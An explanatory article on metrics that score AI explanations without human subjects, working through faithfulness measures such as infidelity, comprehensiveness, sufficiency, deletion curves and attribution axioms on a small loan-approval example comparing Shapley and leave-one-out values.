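# Functionality-grounded metrics for evaluating AI explanations: what they measure and how they are classified

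## Judging an explanation without human subjects

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to data by a computer, that turns an input such as a loan application or a photograph into an output such as a score or a label. The owner of a large model can inspect every part of it and still not know why a given input led to a given output. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A list of all those operations would account for the result completely, but it would be too long for anyone to use.

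An explanation method is a procedure that produces something a person can take in, and that product is the explanation. Functionality-grounded metrics, or functional metrics for short, score explanations by computation, without human subjects. Hundreds of them exist: Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that each proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and condensed the results into 41 groups. (Readers who turn to that review should know that it uses "explanation" for the procedure and "explanans" for the output.)

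Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish five kinds of explanation. The most studied kind, attribution, gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. For a loan application, it might assign 0.3 to the salary and 0.2 to a clean repayment record. For a photograph, it assigns a number to each pixel or patch, and software usually displays them as a heatmap. A rationale is similar but names the important features without numbers, for example the three words in a film review that led a model to label it negative.

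Another kind of explanation is a counterfactual example, a changed input that receives a different output. For a rejected loan application, this could be the same application with $5,000 more in savings, which the model would have approved. A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate the complicated one, such as a decision tree of four yes-or-no questions that reproduces most of a bank's approvals. Some surrogates imitate the model only on inputs similar to a particular one. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, makes many small changes to an input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. The linear model's weights serve as an attribution, so surrogates and attributions can overlap.

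Concept explanations use units larger than pixels or table columns. For example, once a researcher has found a direction in an image classifier's internal activity that corresponds to stripes, a concept explanation might report how much the presence of stripes raised a picture's "zebra" score. Finally, an explanation can be written text, usually from a language model, such as "The application failed because the income is too low for the amount requested." Dembinsky and colleagues exclude sentences produced by filling a template from an attribution, because the attribution is then the thing to evaluate.

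### Three levels of evaluation

For a long time, researchers mostly judged explanations by looking at a few of them. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation to replace it.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with the people who will use it, as they do their real work. For a system that helps doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the experimenter counts the errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well the same people do when other humans write the explanations.

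Human-grounded evaluation keeps human subjects but simplifies the task, so lay people can take part and the experiment costs less. Participants may pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what change to the input would alter it.

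Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Instead, a program scores explanations using a formal definition as a proxy for quality. Typical proxies are the depth of a decision tree and the number of features that a linear model uses. This avoids the time, money and ethics board approval that experiments with people require. Later authors often call it "functionality-grounded" evaluation, as in the 2021 survey *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* and work by Dembinsky and colleagues.

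Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this third level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. They also allowed it where a method is not yet mature or where experiments on human subjects would be unethical. Without that validation, however, a good score is not yet evidence that an explanation will help people. Doshi-Velez and Kim list two sample experiments for this level, and note in brackets for both that someone must first have run the human study. Whether anyone has, and with what result, is contested, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) takes up the question for attributions.

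Even a validated proxy may not work for comparing different kinds of models. Sparsity, meaning that a model uses few elements, lets a researcher rank two linear models by their number of features. But Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes, which are typical examples that some models compare with each new case. There is no reason to think that three features take a reader the same effort to understand as three prototypes.

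Researchers seldom run studies with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database of titles and abstracts and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of these also contained terms such as "user evaluation", and on reading them the researchers found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. That share is best treated as a minimum, because the search missed studies that were not described in the expected words in the title or abstract. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a higher share in a narrower pool. Of 617 papers on explainability at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. A language model did the counting, and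 it agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. The percentages are therefore approximate, but both counts put human studies in a small minority. For attributions in particular, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that most evaluations are functionally-grounded and that tests in real applications remain rare.

### Properties and metrics

A property is a quality that an explanation should have, such as being short or being accurate about the model. A metric is one way to quantify a property. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that the literature often treats the two words as synonyms. The names of the properties also vary between papers, and what one calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity.

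The distinction matters because one property can have many formulas, and the right formula depends on the use. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant receives a list of features to change to get the loan, and will spend effort on each, so a false entry does damage. The scientist studies a model that predicts how proteins interact, and can use knowledge of the field to weed out false entries, but may miss a discovery if the list omits an entry. Both want a list that is accurate about the model, but a metric that penalises false entries suits the applicant, while one that penalises omissions suits the scientist. The two metrics can rank the same pair of lists in opposite orders.

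An explanation's accuracy about the model has more metrics than any other property. Of the 41 groups of metrics in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 18 address it directly and three more in part. Some of these metrics measure how the output changes when the input is changed, others involve retraining the model, and others test whether the explanation changes when the model's parameters are scrambled. As Moshkovitz and colleagues stress, an explanation method can pass one such test and fail another, which has led to long disputes over whether a given method is accurate "at all". A result from a single metric shows how a method performs on that metric, and concluding that the method is accurate requires further argument.

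### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect, or would themselves give as the reason. An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a system with an extra component that writes explanations and was trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations will sound right because it learned to imitate human ones, but nothing in the training ties them to the process that led to the system's output.

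Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. An absurd explanation would have made the judge suspicious. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a related warning that people tend to rate simpler explanations higher, so researchers who rely on ratings may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

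Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a careful human judge cannot, in principle, assess faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject improved performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words in a text whenever the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users will soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights give a false account of what the model did. The example is artificial, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

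The same difficulty arises when someone simply looks at a heatmap. Take a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf that a model has labelled correctly. The model may be sound, in that its output depends on the butterfly, or flawed, in that it depends on the leaf. The explanation may be faithful or unfaithful. That makes four cases:

| Model | Explanation | Where the heatmap lights up |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | The butterfly |
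| Sound | Unfaithful | The leaf, or some other wrong place |
| Flawed | Faithful | The leaf |
| Flawed | Unfaithful | Some other wrong place or, by accident, the butterfly |

A heatmap that looks wrong may come from a flawed model, a flawed explanation or both, and the viewer cannot tell which. A heatmap that looks right can also mislead, because errors in the model and the explanation can cancel out. Dembinsky and colleagues, who make this argument, conclude that a viewer who judges by appearance is right only when the model and the explanation are both correct. In the other cases, people are led to distrust a model that works or, more seriously, to trust one that does not.

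The butterfly example comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied their own attribution method to a picture of a cabbage butterfly and found that it also highlighted pixels on the leaf. They thought the leaf might well have contributed to the label, since these butterflies appear in such surroundings. A score based on the share of highlighted pixels on the animal would have penalized the attribution, even though it may have been accurate. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls this inability to locate the source of an error a central obstacle to designing attribution methods.

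Practitioners nevertheless often judge explanations by how plausible they look. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The most common check, used by 44%, was comparing the explanations with expert knowledge. About 35% used quantitative metrics, and nearly a quarter either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

This gives functional metrics a second justification, different from Doshi-Velez and Kim's. They treat a computed score as an inexpensive substitute for human judges, who remain the final authority. That suits a property such as simplicity, which concerns how much effort a reader needs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be the judges of faithfulness, and that it must be tested on the model itself. But a computed test can also fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)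 points out that a model's internal process is not directly observable. Every faithfulness metric is therefore a proxy that rests on assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the attribution method and from side effects of altering the input. They turned instead to axioms, mathematical conditions that any acceptable attribution ought to meet.

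An explanation can also be faithful without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactual examples that describe a model perfectly but would require a person to change their age or race.

### One model, two attributions

A model small enough to read in full removes the uncertainty about what the model does, and shows how much of the difficulty remains. Suppose that a bank computes an approval score s from three features:

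s = 0.1 + 0.6 × max(salary, savings) + 0.2 × record

Each feature is 1 if the applicant meets the bank's requirement (an adequate salary, adequate savings, a clean repayment record) and 0 otherwise. The term max(salary, savings) is the larger of the two values, so either one is enough to earn the 0.6 and having both earns nothing extra. The formula has only eight possible inputs:

| Features equal to 1 | Score |
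|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Record | 0.3 |
| Salary | 0.7 |
| Savings | 0.7 |
| Salary and savings | 0.7 |
| Salary and record | 0.9 |
| Savings and record | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.9 |

The applicant whose score we want to explain has all three, and so scores 0.9. An attribution also needs a baseline, the value that replaces a feature's own when someone "removes" that feature. Here the baseline is 0 for every feature, and an applicant with nothing scores 0.1. The attribution must determine how much of the 0.8 gap between the two scores to attribute to each feature.

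One answer comes from Shapley values, an idea from the economics of sharing costs. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how far the score rises at each step. The rise depends on the order, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. For n features the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [score just after switching on i − score just before]

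Three features have six orders:

| Order of switching on | Salary | Savings | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, savings, record | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Salary, record, savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Record, salary, savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Savings, salary, record | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Savings, record, salary | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Record, savings, salary | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

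Whichever of salary and savings comes earlier is credited with the whole 0.6. Each comes earlier in half of the orders, so the attribution is 0.3 for salary, 0.3 for savings and 0.2 for record.

The other answer is simpler. Leave-one-out values start from the actual applicant, remove one feature at a time and record the drop:

- Without the salary, the savings still earn the 0.6, so the score stays at 0.9 and the drop is 0.
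- Without the savings, the salary still earns the 0.6, and the drop is again 0.
- Without the clean record, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a drop of 0.2.

This attribution is (0, 0, 0.2).

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows that removing inputs one at a time can underestimate their importance. Its example is a small network in which two inputs are both on and switching off either one changes nothing. Salary and savings have the same structure here, so the leave-one-out values (0, 0, 0.2) give each of them zero, even though an applicant who lost both would drop from 0.9 to 0.3. The Shapley values add up to 0.8, the full gap between the applicant and the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues adopt as an axiom called completeness. The leave-one-out values add up to 0.2, which leaves 0.6 of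 the gap unattributed.

Yet the zeros are true, because if this applicant lost her job and kept her savings, her score would not change. Switching salary on or off changes the score by 0.6 when savings are absent and by 0 when they are present, so no single change for any applicant has the effect of 0.3 that the Shapley values assign to salary. If someone read the Shapley values as a list of features that matter one by one, two of the three entries would be false, a fault that Subhash and colleagues said a loan applicant could not tolerate.

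Ordinary people seem to prefer the even split. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) told participants a story about three men who earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved, which is a max function, and asked them to divide the credit. The answers agreed much better with SHAP, the paper's own method based on Shapley values, than with the other methods tested, which did not include leave-one-out. In a later study, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), 34 participants saw a small decision tree for disease risk with two symptoms, fever and cough, and an equal division was again the most common answer. Some gave more credit to fever, which the tree checked first, and a few gave more to cough. These participants could see the whole model, so Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint that people do not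 know the model does not apply to them. Both studies measured how people like to share credit, which is evidence of plausibility.

The mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Sundararajan and colleagues considered a similar case, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Their own method gives all the credit to the input that equals 1, because it sets the result, while Shapley values give each input half. They admitted that preferring one result over the other seemed "somewhat subjective".

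Both attributions for the loan applicant follow correctly from the same table of eight scores, and how the model works is not in doubt. Before calling one more faithful, an evaluator must decide whether to consider only the removal of one feature from the applicant's full input, or every order in which features could be added, starting from none, to reach her score of 0.9.

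## Faithfulness: testing an explanation against the model's responses

An evaluator can test an attribution or a rationale without looking inside the model, by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the new score with what the explanation implied. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight well-known metrics of this kind into three groups. The first group tests whether the attributions predict how much the score will change. The second tests whether the score changes when the features named in the explanation are altered. Metrics in the third group test either whether the named features alone are enough to maintain the score or whether the other features make no difference to it.

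The loan applicant with an approval score of 0.9 can serve as the test case for all of them. As before, removing a feature means setting it to 0. In real applications, this can produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on, which distorts the scores. That problem doesn't arise here because all eight possible inputs to the approval formula are valid.

### Predicting how far the score moves

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric called infidelity:

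infidelity = the average, over perturbations I, of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here x is the input, s is the model's score, and I lists the amount subtracted from each feature. The product φ·I = φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ is the drop the attribution predicts, and the expression in square brackets is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better. If only the applicant's salary is removed, I is (1, 0, 0) and the predicted drop is the salary's attribution. If several features are removed, the predicted drop is the sum of their attributions.

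| Features removed | Actual drop | Shapley prediction | Leave-one-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Record | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Salary and savings | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Salary and record | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Savings and record | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the Shapley values are off by 0.3 for two of the three features, so their infidelity is (0.09 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 = 0.06. The leave-one-out values score 0. If the evaluator removes all the features at once, the Shapley values score 0 and the leave-one-out values score (0.2 − 0.8)² = 0.36. If the evaluator removes pairs, the Shapley values score 0.06 and the leave-one-out values score 0.12. Averaged over all six partial removals, both attributions have an infidelity of 0.06.

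The example illustrates a general result. Yeh and colleagues proved that several familiar attributions are each optimal under some choice of perturbation. Leave-one-out values are optimal when features are removed one at a time. The gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each feature, is optimal when a single-feature change shrinks towards zero. Any attribution that sums to the total change is optimal when all features are removed together. Shapley values are optimal under a particular weighting of all possible removals, which weights the removal of everything so heavily that the attribution must sum exactly to the total change. With three features, that weighting treats the six partial removals equally. Among attributions that sum to 0.8, the Shapley values then have the lowest error, 0.06, while an attribution that gives salary the whole 0.6 and savings nothing has an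 error of 0.12.

Yeh and colleagues present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. It also means that an evaluator who compares SHAP with leave-one-out on infidelity largely determines the result by choosing the perturbations, so an infidelity score is close to meaningless unless the perturbations are reported with it.

Even a clearly wrong attribution can get a perfect score. Suppose the evaluator removes features only in pairs. The attribution (0.3, 0.3, −0.1) correctly predicts drops of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so its infidelity is 0. But it gives a clean repayment record a negative value, even though a clean record never lowers anyone's score in this formula.

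Infidelity also requires attributions in the right units. It multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attribution must be an effect per unit. Many methods, including SHAP, report a feature's total contribution instead. If the score rises by 0.1 for each $1,000 of savings and an applicant has $5,000, the effect per unit is 0.1 and the total is 0.5. Entering the total into the formula predicts a drop of 2.5 when the savings are removed, but the true drop is 0.5. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two types of attribution separately.

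Faithfulness correlation avoids squared errors and asks only whether predicted and actual drops rise and fall together. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it for a fixed number of removed features:

faithfulness correlation = the correlation, over sets S of that size, between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and s(x) − s(x without S)

The best score is 1 and the worst is −1. For single removals, the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) are lowest for the only feature whose removal causes a drop (0, 0, 0.2), so they score −1, while the leave-one-out values score 1. For pairs, the scores are reversed. They are this extreme because there are only three sets of each size and two of them always tie. With hundreds of features, an evaluator has to sample sets because there are too many to try, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate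 may then be inaccurate. The metric also ignores scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the score unchanged.

### Disturbing the features that the explanation names

A rationale contains no numbers, so it cannot predict the size of a drop. For rationales, the benchmark *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks with human-marked evidence, introduced a simpler pair of metrics. One of them is comprehensiveness, the drop that follows when someone deletes the rationale R from the input:

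comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

A higher score is considered better because it is taken to show that the model depended on the deleted words. The rationale {salary} has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because the model still gives the 0.6 for the savings. The rationale {record} has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

An evaluator can turn an attribution into a rationale by taking its k highest-scoring features, but then has to choose k. Several metrics avoid relying on a single k by removing features one at a time, most important first, and recording the model's score after each removal. For images, *RISE* (2018) plots the probability of the predicted class as it removes pixels and measures the area under this deletion curve. A sharp early drop gives a small area, which counts as a sign of a good explanation.

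The Shapley values tie salary and savings for first place. With ties broken in the order of the list, the score goes 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 as salary, savings and record are removed in turn. Joining these points with straight lines over a total width of 1 gives an area of 0.57 under the curve. The leave-one-out order begins with the record, and its scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 give an area of 0.63. Shapley's smaller area means it does better on deletion, although its first removal does not change the score.

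The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, comes from *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) and averages the drops instead:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × the sum, for k from 0 to L, of [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)]

The original experiments divided images into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the selected squares with random values. For the applicant, removing all three features (L = 3) gives scores of 0.35 for Shapley and 0.30 for leave-one-out, where higher is better. Stopping after one removal reverses the order, with 0 for Shapley and 0.1 for leave-one-out. On images with thousands of regions, evaluators commonly stop early to save time, so they also need to report the stopping point.

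The same paper also removes features in the opposite order, least important first, and measures the gap between the two curves. With a good heatmap, the score should stay high for a long time in this reversed run. Averaged over the four points, the gap is 0.05 for Shapley and −0.05 for leave-one-out. The paper notes that the gap reflects the heatmap, the scoring function that produced it, and how cleanly the procedure removes information. A small gap therefore does not show that the heatmap is at fault.

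Tabular data has its own version. *OpenXAI* (2022), a software library for evaluating explanations, uses the prediction gap on important features, or PGI. It adds random noise to the top k features and averages the absolute change in the score:

PGI = the average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise in the top k features

The published PGI metric combines the results for several values of k, and higher values are better. PGI uses absolute changes, so a feature that lowers the model's score counts as much as one that raises it. Comprehensiveness would give a negative value to a feature that lowers the score.

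Adding noise to features can also rank explanations differently from removing them. Suppose that each selected feature of the applicant has an even chance of dropping to 0. With k = 1, PGI is 0 for Shapley, which selects salary, and 0.1 for leave-one-out, which selects the record. With k = 2, Shapley selects salary and savings, which both drop out only a quarter of the time, so its PGI is 0.15, against 0.1 for leave-one-out. The plain average over k = 1, 2 and 3 is 0.13 for Shapley and 0.15 for leave-one-out, which reverses the ranking from the deletion test.

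### Keeping the named features and discarding the rest

ERASER's other metric, sufficiency, keeps the rationale and deletes everything else:

sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means the rationale is sufficient. An applicant with only a salary scores 0.7, so {salary} has a sufficiency of 0.2. An applicant with only a clean record scores 0.3, so {record} has a sufficiency of 0.6.

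| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0 | 0.2 |
| Record | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Salary and savings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Salary and record | 0.2 | 0 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0 |

{record} has the better comprehensiveness and {salary} the better sufficiency, so the two metrics rank these rationales in opposite orders. They also disagree on rationales with two features. Comprehensiveness is best for salary and savings, the pair whose removal lowers the model's output most, while sufficiency is best for salary and record, the pair that reproduces the full 0.9. A rationale that includes every feature gets the best value on both metrics, so comparisons make sense only between rationales of equal length. ERASER also averages each metric over rationales made of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

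The insertion curve in RISE tests sufficiency, just as the deletion curve tests comprehensiveness. It starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels, most important first. The class probability should rise quickly, so a large area under the curve is good. For the applicant, the curve starts from an empty application with a score of 0.1.

| Order of features | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
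|---|---|---|
| Salary, savings, record (Shapley) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Record, salary, savings (leave-one-out) | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Salary, record, savings | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Shapley does better than leave-one-out on both curves. But the order in the bottom row, which neither attribution produces, has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area of any possible order. Inserting in that order restores one source of money and then the record, bringing the score to 0.9 in two steps. Deleting in that order wastes the first step and leaves the savings in place until the end.

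Similarly, on real images, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion gives better scores to heatmaps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion gives better scores to spread-out ones, since these restore useful secondary detail sooner. When the paper's own method used a finer grid, its deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and its insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper treats deletion as the better metric because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. This reasoning supports trusting the start of a deletion curve but not its end, which, like the start of an insertion curve, comes from images with little of the original left.

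For tabular data, OpenXAI pairs PGI with the prediction gap on unimportant features, or PGU. It adds noise to everything outside the top k, and a small change is good:

PGU = the average of |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with noise in all features except the top k

With the same coin-flip noise and k = 1, PGU is 0.1 for Shapley and 0.15 for leave-one-out, so Shapley does better. With k = 2, PGU is 0.1 for Shapley and 0 for leave-one-out, so leave-one-out does better. Both results reverse the PGI ranking at the same k.

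### Necessary features and sufficient features

Deleting a rationale R is the same as keeping only the other features, so the comprehensiveness of R equals the sufficiency of those features. For example, {salary} has a comprehensiveness of 0 because savings and record together have a sufficiency of 0. A rationale does well on sufficiency if it is enough to reproduce the model's original output, and on comprehensiveness if the remaining features are not enough.

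A feature is necessary for a score if the score falls without it, and sufficient if it can keep the score high by itself. Because the score is a number, both properties are matters of degree. This applicant's salary is unnecessary because she has savings, but it is enough by itself for a score of 0.7. Her clean record is necessary for the full 0.9 but adds little by itself. The redundancy between salary and savings therefore causes the reversal in both the rationale metrics and infidelity. It affects infidelity because removing either feature leaves the score unchanged while removing both lowers it by 0.6, and no pair of fixed importance values can add up to the right change in all three cases.

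Redundancy is common in real data. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so deleting scattered pixels from a photograph barely affects a classifier. Yeh and colleagues delete square patches instead for this reason. The reversals do not need a strange model either. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a score with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the result, and found three attributions that each win on a different metric. On a scale where the full score is 20:

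| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Features that work only in combination cause the opposite problem from redundancy, and Shanklin and colleagues show how this could affect borrowers. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with the largest Shapley values, measured against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this rule produces the same notices as maximizing a weighted form of faithfulness correlation.

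They then imagine an applicant for whom a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when both are present. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 of the 4 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, and if the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Removing factors one at a time would rank history and credit use highest, but it would count their joint effect twice, giving a total of 13.5 points instead of 9.5. It would also miss both of two faults if either alone were enough to trigger a penalty, because the penalty would remain when only one was removed.

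Logicians approach sufficiency more strictly, looking for sets of features that guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from such a set without losing the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets. The applicant's output of 0.9 has two, one with salary and record and the other with savings and record, so all three features are relevant even though leave-one-out gives two of them zero. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that, for any number of features, there are on/off functions for which Shapley values mislead about relevance. The proof does not show how often trained models resemble these functions.

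Some applied work now reports necessity and sufficiency separately. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment* combined SHAP with counterfactual examples to calculate both for the features of a diagnostic model. It also counted how often each feature had to change to turn one diagnosis into another. Separating the two is useful to clinicians because a finding that is sufficient for a diagnosis calls for different checks from one whose absence would overturn it.

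### Recent uses

Developers of new explanation methods use these metrics mainly to show that their method beats older ones. In *CID*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) generated counterfactual examples, some that flipped a classifier's decision and some that didn't. They then ranked features by how much each one differed between the two sets. On two medical datasets, they compared this ranking with those from SHAP, LIME and DiCE, a tool for producing counterfactual examples. They removed a feature by replacing it with its average value, and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over every possible number of features.

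On the diabetes data, CID had a comprehensiveness of 0.54, compared with 0.13 for both SHAP and LIME, and a sufficiency of −0.13, compared with about 0.37 for both. A negative sufficiency means that the model was, on average, more confident with part of the input masked than with the full input, which conflicts with the metric's assumption that the full input is the best case. On the heart disease data, CID and LIME scored nearly the same, with 1.80 and 1.82 for comprehensiveness and 2.21 and 2.27 for sufficiency.

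The heart disease values cannot follow from the formula that Conti and colleagues give, because an average of differences between probabilities cannot exceed 1. The most likely explanation is that the totals were not divided by the number of steps, which would not change the ranking of methods but would make the numbers useless for comparison with other papers.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) tested PGI and PGU on models that adversaries had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. PGU failed to tell genuine explanations from spurious ones in 7 of 10 cases, and PGI failed in 3 of 10. Both also ranked randomly generated explanations surprisingly high. The paper's explanation is that PGI and PGU are too similar to LIME and SHAP, so a model that fools the methods also fools the metrics. If so, a good PGU score is weak evidence that a SHAP explanation is faithful.

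### Axioms as tests

An axiom can serve as a test with a yes-or-no result. Completeness is the easiest to check, because it takes only two runs of the model:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = s(x) − s(baseline)

The Shapley values pass the completeness test. The leave-one-out values fall short by 0.6, and squaring that gives 0.36, their infidelity score when the evaluator removed everything. The completeness test is thus a perturbation test with a single perturbation. It is a weak test because the attribution (0, 0, 0.8), which gives the clean record all the credit, also passes.

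Other axioms exclude that answer. Symmetry requires equal values for features that play identical roles, as salary and savings do. Linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, so 0.6 × max(salary, savings) and 0.2 × record can be treated separately. If a feature with no effect on a model must also receive zero, completeness assigns 0.2 to the record and 0.6 to salary and savings together. Symmetry splits the 0.6 evenly, and the Shapley values are the only attribution left. The rule about features without effect is often called "sensitivity", a name that Yeh and colleagues and Bhatt and colleagues use for something unrelated, how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

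*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues for comparing methods by their axioms because such results are theorems. A method that satisfies completeness does so for every model and dataset, whereas a ranking by deletion curve may change with the dataset. The survey adds that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. That makes the choice explicit, but someone who wants to know what happens if the applicant loses her job has no reason to prefer completeness.

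Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that when a model depends on a single feature, completeness and the rule about features without effect fully determine the attribution as f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ), the output at the input's value minus the output at the baseline's. With linearity added and a smooth model, every permitted attribution equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the attribution changes gradually as the model changes, this remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature. All methods that satisfy the axioms therefore give nearly the same answer for a nearly linear model, and they may share the known faults of gradients, such as highlighting the edges of objects in a picture. The methods can differ widely when the model is sharply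 curved, because the bound is then loose.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They define attributions for the simplest functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build other models from these. One version scores a feature by the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary freely. If all combinations are equally likely, the loan applicant's salary and savings each get 0.8 and her record gets 0.75. These scores do not add up to a meaningful total, and the method does not require them to.

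### The impossibility theorems

A more serious objection to completeness is that, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. The theorem applies to both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues.

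The theorem applies to a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input, such as whether slightly more savings would raise the score. Someone answers the question by applying a rule to the attribution. The rule's lowest chance of answering "yes" over all models for which "yes" is right, plus its lowest chance of answering "no" over all models for which "no" is right, is at most 1, which flipping a coin already achieves.

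Suppose, for example, that savings can now take any value, that the baseline is $0, and that an applicant has $5,000. Under model A, the score rises steadily from 0.1 at $0 to 0.6 at $5,000 and 0.7 at $6,000. Under model B, it rises faster, to 0.8 at $4,000, then falls to 0.6 at $5,000 and 0.4 at $6,000. Both models go from 0.1 to 0.6 between baseline and applicant, so a complete attribution gives savings 0.5 in both. But more savings would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. A rule that predicts this effect from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about B as often as it is right about A. Linearity extends the argument to models that add up separate functions of many features.

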